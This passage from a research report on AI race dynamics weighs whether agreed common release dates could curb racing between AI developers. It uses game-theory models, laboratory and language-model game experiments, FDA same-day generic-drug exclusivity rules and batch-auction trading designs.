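The lag result also relies on a harsher threat than the basic model. When firms can see each other, the leader can slow down, let its rival catch up and return to pacing. With a hidden lag, pacing holds in the paper's model because both firms would race forever once either detected cheating. Developers that could talk after a breach would have reason to abandon that threat, as in the repeated games above, and a weaker threat would sustain pacing only if the lag were shorter.

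### What an agreed wait does to the lag

The formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that release ties can make pacing unsustainable, although the paper does not analyse such ties. If rivals learn about a system only when it is released, an agreement to hold back finished systems also delays when rivals learn about them. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and developers normally release a capability 0.4 units of time after building it. Pacing is then sustainable, because the lag is below the limit of 0.61. An agreement that adds a wait of 0.3 raises the lag to 0.7, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and developers might race to build new capabilities even while fully complying with the agreed release date.

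Disclosing internal progress would avoid this. A firm is tempted to cheat because its rival takes time to find out, and a release delay that both firms share does not change how cheating compares with pacing. If developers had to report internal progress within 0.1 units of time, the relevant lag in the example would be 0.1, however long they waited to release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes the same argument for revealing progress before deployment, and suggests embedding outside evaluators in the firms as one way to do it.

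How much development stays hidden depends on the kind of tie. A common release date gives rivals no information about each other's internal progress before the date arrives. Under a trigger with a grace period, a developer gives notice that it has a system ready, so its rivals know about that system during the wait, but not about whatever the developer builds next. A tie that ignores the order of releases without postponing any of them doesn't change the lag.

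A tie could also make pacing easier if it reduced the profit that a leader takes from its rival. Suppose it lowered α from 2 to 1.5 and β from 1 to 0.5, so that a lead shifts less profit between the firms but joint progress stays equally valuable. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag would rise from 0.09 to 0.20. At 0.9, racing would stop being an equilibrium when firms can see each other, and pacing would hold at any lag. But a tie that covers only release dates may not reduce this profit much, since buyers would still reward the more capable system. If the tie also adds a wait, the total lag, including that wait, has to stay below the new limit.

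The assumption that unreleased systems earn nothing favors the developers. If a developer used a hidden system to speed up its research, it would build a larger lead in the same time, and the tolerable lag would be shorter than the table shows.

### Why faster monitoring can make things worse

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, treat slowing down as a permanent stop. Two firms develop at the same speed until they choose to quit. Only further development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they already have.

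If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past a ceiling, the first point at which a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would advance no further. At that point, the proportional gain in profit from developing a little more no longer exceeds the hazard. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue, so neither goes beyond it. The argument extends to more than two firms. The race also has a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had not developed at all.

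One of their examples shows how much rivalry matters. Two firms compete for market share, and the hazard at time t is 0.2e^(0.4t). If shares did not depend on who was ahead, both firms would stop at about 1.0. When shares respond to a lead as strongly as the example assumes, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5. Halving that response lowers the ceiling to about 2.5. An agreement that made a lead less valuable could therefore shorten the race considerably without anyone enforcing a stopping date.

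A common stopping date works badly by comparison. Fudenberg and Koh show that if both firms plan to stop together before the ceiling, each gains by continuing after the other has stopped, so they can stop together only at the ceiling itself. An agreed date also fails in a preemption game such as Fudenberg and Tirole's, but there it fails because firms move too early rather than carry on too long.

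When one firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues until news of the stop arrives. In a numerical example with a constant hazard of 1, endless racing becomes an equilibrium if the average delay in this news exceeds 15 units of time, although stopping together is still possible. If the average delay is shorter, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium.

A much shorter delay is enough to cause trouble when firms also doubt each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may be facing a rival that will never stop, and trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival would otherwise race on, which limits how likely an endless race can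 be.

Faster monitoring moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. The table applies the formulas to the same example, for firms that trust each other with 8.3 percent probability.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens at 8.3 percent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% | Rational firms both stop at once, or both race forever |
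| 1.0 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both race forever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race is no longer certain |

When news travels slowly, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped must keep racing in danger for a long time, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, but if both firms wait, neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels even faster, because a rational rival will soon see the stop and follow.

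The improvement at the bottom of the table is modest. At 8.3 percent trust and a delay of 0.5, the probability that two rational firms race forever could still be up to about 90 percent. At 20 percent trust, that limit falls to about 12 percent. Better monitoring therefore needs to come with somewhat more trust. An agreement that introduces slow or partial monitoring may do worse than one with almost no monitoring.

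The trust levels are low because a race leaves firms so badly off in this example. Stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18 and stopping alone 0.74, so a firm risks little by stopping even if its rival probably won't. In the earlier payoff table, a firm needed 75 percent confidence that its rival would wait, because it would lose more by waiting alone than it could gain if both waited.

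### How far the models apply to AI developers

The two papers assume that danger arises at different stages, which affects what a release tie could do about it. In *Racing to Ruin*, development itself is dangerous, so a tie that changes only release dates leaves the danger in place. In the version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a hidden lag, unreleased systems are harmless, so a delay in release also delays the danger. Real systems can cause harm both before and after release, and delaying release does not protect against an accident at the developer.

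Fudenberg and Koh also consider a variant in which the danger doesn't end when development stops. A permanent background risk remains, set by the most advanced technology anyone has built. Firms then respond to how much further development would add to that risk. A high risk that didn't rise with further development would not stop the race. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology would prolong it, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

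Developers that stop can usually start again. When Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, the ceiling no longer holds. The threat to resume could support an earlier stop than the ceiling allows or keep the race going beyond it.

These models also assume that everyone knows the hazard, but AI developers disagree about it. With the numbers used for pacing, a developer that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would prefer to race even if its rival estimated it at 0.9 and offered to slow down. Better evidence about the danger might do more to help the two reach an agreement than any rule about release dates.

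The main results describe two identical firms with no other developers. A third developer that kept racing would push the frontier above the safety threshold by itself, so the other two would give up profit by pacing and still face the hazard. A developer far behind the frontier would matter less at first, because only the leading system creates danger in either model, but it could take the lead while the others held back. The firms in the models also calculate all their payoffs correctly, which people and language models playing AI race games may not do.

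## Laboratory experiments on timing and cooperation

Experimenters have had people play games like those above, paying them according to their choices. The results support two ideas behind a release tie: people move early when the first mover takes the prize, and they cooperate more when they can respond to each other quickly. Apart from the all-pay auctions described earlier, these experiments do not vary how ties are treated.

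### Investing before a rival does

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, gave 72 students an investment opportunity whose value moved up and down on a screen. The value started at 50 and tended to rise, but the opportunity could expire at any moment. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80, and earned the value minus that cost by investing. The students played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in random groups of three, in which only the first to invest earned the profit. The students earned $19.56 on average.

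The opportunity lasted an average of 29 seconds for half the students and 67 seconds for the other half, who therefore had more reason to wait. In theory, a student with a cost of 50 who plays alone should wait until the value reaches 75 in the short version and 90 in the long one. With two rivals, the same student should invest when the value is just under 60 in both versions.

The median student playing alone invested at about 80 in the short version and 87 in the long one. In groups of three, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) also emphasise this drop in the published paper. The students followed the theory closely when they had rivals, but invested earlier than the theoretical optimum when they were alone.

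The longer-lasting opportunity made students more patient when they were alone but made no significant difference when they had rivals. If AI developers behave similarly, making an extra month of testing more useful would do little to delay a release as long as the first mover still takes most of the prize.

The students hurried more with practice. In the rounds where the value rose highest, the profit at which they invested fell over the 25 competitive rounds from about 7 points to 4.4 in the short version, and from 7.8 to 2.7 in the long one. The best fixed target, given what the others were doing, was about 7.5, so the students ended up investing too early, although their average earnings stayed close to the prediction.

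The student with the lowest cost invested first about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost did so less than 5 percent of the time. The student who could gain the most from the investment therefore usually made it, but because of competition, they invested at a lower value than they would have waited for alone.

The game represents an extreme first-mover advantage, since the first investment decided the outcome. Students learned what their rivals had done only after the round, when it was too late to respond, but even detecting a rival's move sooner would not have helped them.

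### Cooperation when rivals can respond quickly

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma in which they could respond to each other. Students played for 60 seconds and then changed partners, for 32 rounds. They earned points at a rate of 10 when both cooperated and 0 when cooperating alone. The rate was 14 or 18 for defecting alone and 4 or 8 when both defected.

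In the continuous version, students could switch at any moment and saw their partner's switches almost instantly. In another version, the minute had eight equal parts, and students saw their partner's choice only at the end of each part. In the one-shot version, they saw it only when the minute was over. The table shows the share of time the median pair spent cooperating once behaviour had settled.

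| Payoff from defecting alone | Payoff if both defect | Continuous | Eight parts | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Payoffs mattered much less when responses were fast. In the continuous version, the median response to a defection took 0.6 seconds, so a defector usually gained less than a cent. Most students kept cooperating until the last few seconds. This fits Steg's observation that firms could keep to a joint date if they ignored very small gains.

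Friedman and Oprea then varied the lag directly, dividing the minute into anything from two to 60 parts. With two or four parts, cooperation never got started. With 60, it came close to the continuous level. In between, it fell almost in a straight line as the lag grew, as their formula had predicted:

share of time spent cooperating = 1 − √2 · x/(10 − y) · τ.

Here x is the payoff from defecting alone, y is the payoff when both defect, and τ is the lag as a share of the period. When x = 18 and y = 4, lengthening the lag by each additional 1 percent of the period lowers cooperation by about 4 percentage points. In the models of hidden development, pacing stops being an equilibrium once the lag passes a limit, but in the laboratory cooperation declined gradually before it disappeared.

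The formula becomes 1 − 4.7τ when rescaled to the payoff table for developers A and B, where the lone early mover gets 14. Over a one-year agreement, the developers would cooperate 82 percent of the time with a two-week detection lag, 21 percent with a two-month lag, and not at all with a lag beyond about two and a half months. The evidence for the formula comes from one-minute games, so these figures extrapolate far beyond it, but they show how quickly a lag of ordinary length could become a problem.

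The students could also undo a defection. When one student stopped cooperating with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually resumed cooperation 85 percent of the time. A release is harder to undo, so the experiment is more relevant to a long series of releases, or to pacing, than to a single release date.

### When everyone knows the end

Theory predicts that players who know which round is last will not cooperate in any earlier round. In the slower ten-round experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, cooperation started to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

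Fast responses weaken this effect. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) compared games that ended at a known time with games of the same average length that could end at any moment. Cooperation was about equally common under both rules in 60-second games, but in 20-second games it was more common when players knew the end time.

Players who knew when the game would end cooperated more at the start and defected more at the end. With experience, they defected later, whereas players in slower games typically learn to defect earlier.

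A known expiry date might therefore weaken a release tie less than theory suggests, as long as developers can respond quickly. But the last second of these games was worth no more than any other, whereas developers may expect the last release to decide the contest.

### The AI race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play rival technology companies, of whom 340 finished. In each round, each member of a pair chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

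If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. The loser faced no such risk, unlike in the race models, where a disaster hurts both firms.

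The table compares expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round with what people did from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, these fixed choices form a stag hunt in which both players do far better if both choose Safe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted it would. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 percent treatment, which they added later.

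One reason may be that even a tiny lead won the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always plays Safe can expect 99 points by choosing Unsafe just once and finishing half a step ahead, compared with 59 points for always playing Safe.

Tied leaders split the prize equally in every treatment, so the experiment does not test whether a release tie would make people play more safely. The payoffs suggest that if a half-step lead counted as a tie, one Unsafe choice would bring only 54 points, less than staying Safe, but two Unsafe choices would win outright and bring 89. In this example, breaking away would remain profitable unless the rule treated leads of up to two steps as ties.

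Rivals' choices were the best predictor of players' behaviour. In one of the regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, but it is consistent with people rushing because their rivals did.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only in some circumstances, such as after both players had just chosen Safe. That result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In simpler regressions, being behind had no clear effect.

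### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. How often players chose Unsafe varied far more from model to model than it had for people with any change in risk. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

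The models also reacted differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time at the lowest risk and 54 percent of the time at the highest, while GPT-5-nano chose it 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest.

Adding players had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. Tied leaders also shared the prize equally in this version, so it does not test the effect of ties.

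A short description of the player affected the models' choices more than the number of rivals did. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt to describe a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points across seven models.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a model's choices depend so much on the prompt that they are poor evidence of how a company would behave.

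### Role-play with governments and companies

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe patterns that the game's three senior facilitators remembered from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

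Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, but this did not make them cooperate. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it. Even after teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Theft of model weights or algorithms, which can erase a lead, was among the most frequent events.

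This evidence is much weaker than that from the experiments because it consists of recollections rather than counts, and the facilitators had no comparison group. The game's rules may also produce some of the patterns, including the simultaneous finishes. It is still a useful warning that an agreed slowdown can fail through deception, which was almost impossible in the other games.

### How far the results carry over to AI developers

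In some ways, the experiments made cooperation harder than it might be for AI developers. The players were anonymous strangers who could not talk, make promises or sign contracts. Developers know each other, have reputations to protect and could ask an outsider to check that they keep an agreement.

The difference in stakes works in the other direction. Students may not bother to defect for less than a cent, but a developer could be tempted by the same share of a frontier model's revenue. People might also take the 90 percent risk in the race game more seriously if they could lose a company instead of £2.

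Players in the continuous games also had identical payoffs and could respond equally fast, unlike developers whose systems are months apart. In the preemption game, however, players had different costs, and the one with the lowest cost usually moved first.

The largest difference between these experiments and AI development is probably how much each side can see of what the other is doing. In the continuous games, each player saw the other's switch within a fraction of a second. In the race game, players saw their rival's progress and previous choices before every move, and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. AI developers see much less of each other's work. If a breach stayed hidden for a quarter of an agreement's duration, the closest experiment would be Friedman and Oprea's four-part game, in which cooperation never got started.

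## Drug regulation records: same-day filings and concurrent approvals

The first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patents in order to sell a generic, or cheaper copy, could win six months of protection from most other generics. The clearest case of a regulator creating ties between rivals came in July 2003, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that all companies that applied on the same first day would count as first.

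### The prize for challenging a patent first

Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can apply to sell a generic before the brand's patents expire if it argues that they are invalid or that its own version does not infringe them. The brand's maker may then sue, which generally delays FDA approval by up to 30 months. To reward companies for risking a lawsuit, the law gives the first challenger 180 days of exclusivity, during which the FDA will not approve generics from later challengers. The brand's maker can still sell its drug and may also sell an unbranded version.

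The prize is valuable because a lone generic can charge almost as much as the brand. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs, but Competition Still Lags* (2019) cites an FDA analysis of 1999–2004 sales, which found that the first generic saved buyers little but the second sold for about half the brand's price.

Until 1998, the FDA gave exclusivity only to a challenger that had won its patent case, and just three applicants qualified in 14 years. After court rulings that year, the first challenger could also qualify if it settled or the brand's maker never sued. More than 60 applications earned exclusivity over the next five years. Grabowski, Brain and colleagues report in *Pharmaceutical Patent Challenges* (2017) that over 80 percent of the new drugs that first faced generic competition in 2011 and 2012 had faced a patent challenge, compared with an average of less than 20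 percent before 1998.

### Queues outside an FDA building

Companies often knew the first possible filing day years ahead, because the law lets challengers apply four years after the FDA approves a new kind of drug. Several would have applications ready that day, and some tried to be first by delivering theirs in person. According to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2003), company representatives camped next to the FDA building for one day to more than three weeks, and one applicant videotaped its arrival to prove that it had come first.

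In mid-May 2003, a representative arrived to hold first place for several applications, one of which the FDA could not accept until mid-December. The building's owner complained about safety and liability, and the FDA told the representative to leave.

The FDA considered several ways to pick a single winner. A supervised line starting at 12:01 a.m. would have caused disputes over who was there first and put companies that applied by mail at a disadvantage. Time stamps would have reflected little more than an application's place in a pile of mail. A lottery would have been no more random, but the FDA found no support for one in the law. It also rejected submission by fax, partly because machines could jam.

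The FDA decided that an application filed on the same day as another was not "previous" to it. All complete applications that challenged a patent on the first day would therefore share the exclusivity, and those filed on later days would get none. The agency set out this rule in its guidance *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003), where it saw "no public health reason to encourage and reward competition" over minutes or seconds.

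### Why order within the day stopped mattering

The same-day rule is a tie window that lasts one day. People usually have a reason to move just before a tie window opens, but here the law bars the FDA from accepting a challenge before the four years are up. The FDA also decides which generics to approve during the 180 days, so it can make two applicants equal without persuading pharmacies or patients to ignore who applied first.

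An application that arrives one day late still earns no share of the exclusivity, so companies have a strong reason to be ready on the first day. The rule gave them no extra time to prepare. It removed the need to camp outside, which had taken applicants' time and money but probably did little harm to the applications themselves. The case is therefore good evidence that a regulator can end a contest over small differences in timing, but weak evidence that a tie would lead AI developers to test more.

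The earliest date for a challenge was harder to predict when a brand's maker obtained a new patent after generic companies had already applied. The maker had 30 days to report the patent to the FDA, so it partly controlled when challenges could begin. Applicants often filed exactly 30 days after the patent was issued, hoping to catch the first day. The FDA's draft guidance *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) describes a later rule that bars companies from challenging a patent until the first working day after the FDA publishes the patent, which again gives them all the same earliest date.

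AI developers have no comparable first day because they can usually release a system when they choose, and they get most of their reward from customers rather than a regulator. A government buyer could create such a day by accepting no bids before a set date, but only for its own contracts.

### What sharing leaves unequal

Companies that file on the same day may receive approval months apart, because the FDA approves each application only when that application is ready. The 180-day exclusivity period starts for all of them as soon as one begins selling, and it runs without interruption. In an example from the FDA's draft guidance, three companies receive approval on the same day but launch at different times.

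| Company | Launch | Days of exclusivity left |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starts the clock | 180 |
| B | Day 30 | 150 |
| C | Day 179 | 1 |

If B and C launched more than 180 days after A, A would have the whole period to itself. The FDA cited this in 2003 as a reason to think the rule would preserve competition. Companies no longer had to compete over their place in line, but they could still gain by winning approval and launching sooner. An AI release tie that covered only the announcement of a system would have the same weakness, since developers would compete over when customers could use it.

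Congress rewrote the exclusivity rules in December 2003, less than six months after the FDA issued its guidance. The new law kept the same-day tie by defining a "first applicant" as any company that files a complete challenge on the first day anyone does. But it replaced the separate exclusivity period for each patent with a single period for each drug product, and it counted each strength of a drug as a different product.

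This change can leave one of the tied companies without any exclusivity. Suppose that A and B file on the same day for a drug with two patents, an earlier one on its active ingredient and a later one on its formulation. A challenges both, while B challenges only the formulation patent and agrees to wait until the ingredient patent expires. If A wins or settles and launches early, the only 180-day exclusivity period may end before B can enter. Under the earlier approach, B could have kept some exclusivity based on the formulation patent. Grabowski and colleagues argue that the new law therefore encouraged first-day filers to challenge more of a brand's patents.

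First applicants can also lose their exclusivity individually, for example by failing to launch in time, withdrawing the application, failing to obtain tentative approval in time or making certain agreements with competitors. If every first applicant loses it, it does not pass to later applicants. These rules limit how long a company can hold exclusivity without using it.

### How many companies share the prize

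FDA's *Paragraph IV Certifications List* (2026), updated on 27 October, gives the number of applications that challenged each drug's patents on the first day.

| Drug | First-day filing date | Applications | First approval among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliquis | 28 December 2016 | 25 | December 2019 |
| Zytiga, 250 mg | 28 April 2015 | 13 | October 2018 |
| Otezla | 22 March 2018 | 11 | February 2021 |
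| Treanda, powder | 4 June 2013 | 10 | December 2022 |

Such large groups are unusual. In the part of the list from abacavir to bosutinib, about four in five entries with a count have only one first-day application. Many of these are for new strengths or formulations of an existing drug. The largest groups tend to form around new drugs that open to challenge on a known date. Clarivate, a data company, found an average of about 13 generic applicants per drug across 16 new drugs that opened to challenge in 2018.

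Companies that file for a generic on the same day do not necessarily launch it on the same day. A Zytiga generic went on sale three weeks after the first approval, but the FDA's list still shows no launch for any of the 25 applicants for generic Eliquis, almost seven years after the agency approved the first of them. Patents can keep a generic off the market long after the FDA approves it.

### What sharing does to prices and patent challenges

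When several first applicants launch together, they split the sales that one would otherwise have had, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in *FDA Updates Paragraph IV Certification to Spur Development Investment*. They also compete on price. If the pattern in the FDA's older analysis holds, buyers can get much of the benefit of a second generic during the 180 days instead of after them. Split sales and lower prices make the period less profitable for each company, which could discourage companies from challenging patents at all.

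Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Patent challenge and generic entry*, use a model to estimate that a 180-day exclusivity period is worth $5.7 million on average. Bringing a generic to market through a patent challenge costs $6.04 million on average, about $2.1 million more than doing so without one. Two companies that split the $5.7 million equally would get $2.85 million each, enough to cover the extra cost, but three would get $1.9 million each, which is too little. Price competition would lower both shares.

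This simple division leaves out the profit a challenger can make outside the 180 days, which is another reason to challenge. Zhang and Zhao find that generics with a patent challenge enter the market seven years earlier on average than those without one. They also cite a much larger prize for some drugs, up to $60 million, which would give each of 25 companies $2.4 million if they shared it equally and prices did not fall.

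In the model, changing the value of exclusivity has a modest effect on the number of patent challenges. The share of generic applications that challenge a patent is 14.4 percent with the current exclusivity and 10.3 percent without any. Extending exclusivity to two years, about four times its current length, raises the share only to 15.4 percent. Sharing exclusivity reduces its value to each company without eliminating it, so the same-day rule probably discourages fewer challenges than ending exclusivity would. The rule may even attract some companies that would not have filed a challenge if they had expected to be fifth in line.

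These estimates come from a model based largely on sales to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The model does not include payments from brand-name drug companies to generic companies, and the estimates do not measure the effect of the same-day rule.

### When a reserved place slows things down

Companies with exclusivity were often slow to launch their generics, although lawmakers had expected exclusivity to bring generics to market quickly. *Marketing of First Generic Drugs Approved by U.S. FDA* (Chahal, Patel and Shimer, 2021) covers the first approved generics of 687 drugs. Among generics whose makers had challenged a patent, 50 percent of those that received exclusivity went on sale within six months of approval, compared with 69 percent of those that had never been eligible for it. By the end of the study, the shares that had launched were almost equal, at 82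 and 84 percent respectively.

Settlements seem to explain part of the delay. When a court decided the patent case, 65 percent of the generics went on sale within six months of approval, compared with 38 percent when the companies settled or the case was dismissed. A settlement may require the generic company to wait, and while it waits, its unused exclusivity can block later challengers. Chahal and colleagues call this "parking" the exclusivity.

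The comparison does not prove that exclusivity caused the delay. Most of the ineligible companies reached the market first because an earlier applicant had forfeited or given up its exclusivity, so their drugs may have differed in other ways. But the study shows how one company's exclusivity can delay every applicant behind it. A release tie that made developers wait for the slowest member would create a similar problem unless that member's right to delay the others expired.

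### Clauses that move an entry date forward

Drug companies also create something close to a tie by contract. When a generic company settles a patent case, the settlement usually allows it to start selling on a set date before the patent expires. Many settlements add an acceleration clause, which FDLI's *Antitrust Treatment of Acceleration Provisions in Hatch-Waxman Settlements* (2020) defines as a term that lets the company launch earlier if another generic reaches the market before that date.

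Suppose company C has settled and may enter on 1 January 2030. Company D is still fighting the patent and is sure it can win the right to enter on 1 July 2029 by spending another $30 million. If D gives up, it can also enter on 1 January 2030. A lone generic earns $10 million a month, and two generics earn $4 million a month each. Assume for now that neither company has exclusivity. The table shows what each would earn in the last six months of 2029 if D kept fighting.

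| C's settlement | C's earnings | D's earnings | D's earnings after legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration clause | 0 | $60 million | $30 million |
| Acceleration clause | $24 million | $24 million | −$6 million |

With the clause, C can launch on the same day as D, so D no longer gains by getting ahead. The clause also protects C from losing sales while it waits. In the payoff table for AI developers A and B, a clause like this would lower the 14 that a developer gets by going early alone and raise the 4 that its rival gets by waiting.

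The main objection is that such a clause can delay generics. With the same figures, D now loses money by continuing its patent challenge, so it gives up, and patients wait six more months for any generic. Drake and McGuire (2022), in *Most-Favored Entry Clauses in Drug Patent Litigation Settlements*, argue that the clause can amount to a payment from the brand's maker to the generic company. It can lead the settling company to accept a later entry date and can delay other challengers.

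The objection is stronger if C holds the 180-day exclusivity. Once D won, C could launch immediately and sell without competition from D for almost all of that period, so D would have paid $30 million to help its rival. Without the clause, C would have to wait until its January date and might forfeit its exclusivity by failing to launch in time.

*Most-Favored Entry Clauses in Drug-Patent Litigation Settlements* (Elzinga, Kovacheva and Saravia, 2024) replies that Drake and McGuire's analysis does not fully reflect how the industry works and how the FDA regulates it. A clause can have a harmless purpose, because C may refuse any fixed date if a rival could enter first and take its customers. Counting how often companies use the clauses would not settle the dispute, because a clause that never takes effect may be redundant or may have deterred every challenger that would have triggered it.

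A US judge took the objection seriously in a case about the narcolepsy drug Xyrem, mostly refusing to dismiss claims against the companies involved. According to the law firm Haug Partners, the court held that the clauses threatened early entrants with "profit-crushing competition". The ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

AI developers could put a similar clause in an agreement on a common date, so that one party's early release would free the others to release too. The main objection to the clause in drug settlements is that it discourages early entry, but a release tie is meant to do that. But the clause would help only developers whose systems were ready. A generic company can win FDA approval and build stock while it waits, whereas an AI developer may still have work to finish. If it released its system anyway, the clause would have caused the kind of hurried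 release that the tie was meant to prevent.

### Project Orbis

The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 to coordinate the timing of regulators' decisions, so that several countries could review the same cancer drug at about the same time. Australia and Canada were the first partners, and Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil and others soon joined. The regulators discuss an application under confidentiality agreements, but each makes its own decision.

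*Project Orbis* (De Claro et al., 2020) describes the program's first year, when regulators received 60 applications belonging to 16 projects and granted 38 approvals. The median gap between a company's submission to the FDA and its submission to a partner agency was 0.6 months. Partner submissions ranged from almost a month before the FDA submission to nine months after it. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partner agencies.

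These figures show that regulators can review a product almost in parallel while staying independent. They offer little evidence about rival companies, because each project normally covers one company's drug in several countries. A competitor can still submit its own drug earlier and reach patients first in all of them. A similar programme for AI could narrow the gaps between one system's release dates in different countries, but two developers would still have just as much reason to race each other.

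## Statistical studies of trading, scientific priority and hiring dates

The FDA ended a race to apply minutes before rivals by treating all applications submitted on the first day as equal. Economists have proposed a similar rule for stock exchanges, where traders compete over millionths of a second. Scientists and employers also compete to move first, with careers at stake.

### How a batch auction works

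Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this rule for a race to trade faster. They propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together in an auction, so that orders received in the same interval are treated as tied on arrival time.

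Suppose a trading firm, M, has a standing offer to sell 100 shares at £10.01. The price of a closely related security jumps, and every fast trader can see that the shares are now worth £10.05. M sends a message to cancel its offer, while five other firms send orders to buy at the old price.

If the exchange processes messages one at a time, a buyer whose message arrives first gains £4 at M's expense. When all six firms are equally fast, M avoids this loss only one time in six. A firm that is a millionth of a second faster than the rest wins the whole £4, so each firm has a reason to keep paying for more speed. M also has to quote worse prices to ordinary investors to cover its losses.

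In a batch auction, the same events go differently:

1. The exchange collects messages for a tenth of a second without acting on them.
2. If the price jump comes 30 milliseconds into the interval, M has 70 milliseconds left to cancel. Its cancellation counts even if the buyers' orders arrived earlier.
3. At the end of the interval, the exchange finds the single price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer, and every trade takes place at that price.

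Even if M fails to cancel, it loses little, because the five buyers want 500 shares in total and only 100 are for sale. A buyer that bids £10.01 loses to one that bids £10.02, and the bidding continues until the price is close to £10.05. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes this as a shift from competition on speed to competition on price.

Speed still helps near the end of an interval. If the buyers react 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than M, they can catch M only when the news leaves them enough time to react before the interval ends but leaves M too little. With intervals of a tenth of a second, the news arrives in that window about once in 10,000 times.

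The ratio would be much worse for AI releases. If two developers finish their systems 30 days apart and the tie windows last 90 days, a window will end between the two dates about a third of the time. Developers can also aim for the last day of a window, whereas traders cannot choose when news breaks.

If an exchange instead delayed every message by the same amount, this would not help M, because the messages would still arrive in the same order. Similarly, requiring each AI developer to wait 60 days after finishing its own system would not change the gap between rivals.

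### What trading races cost

Standard exchange data include completed trades but not the failed attempts of slower traders, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a race took place. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses message data from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts.

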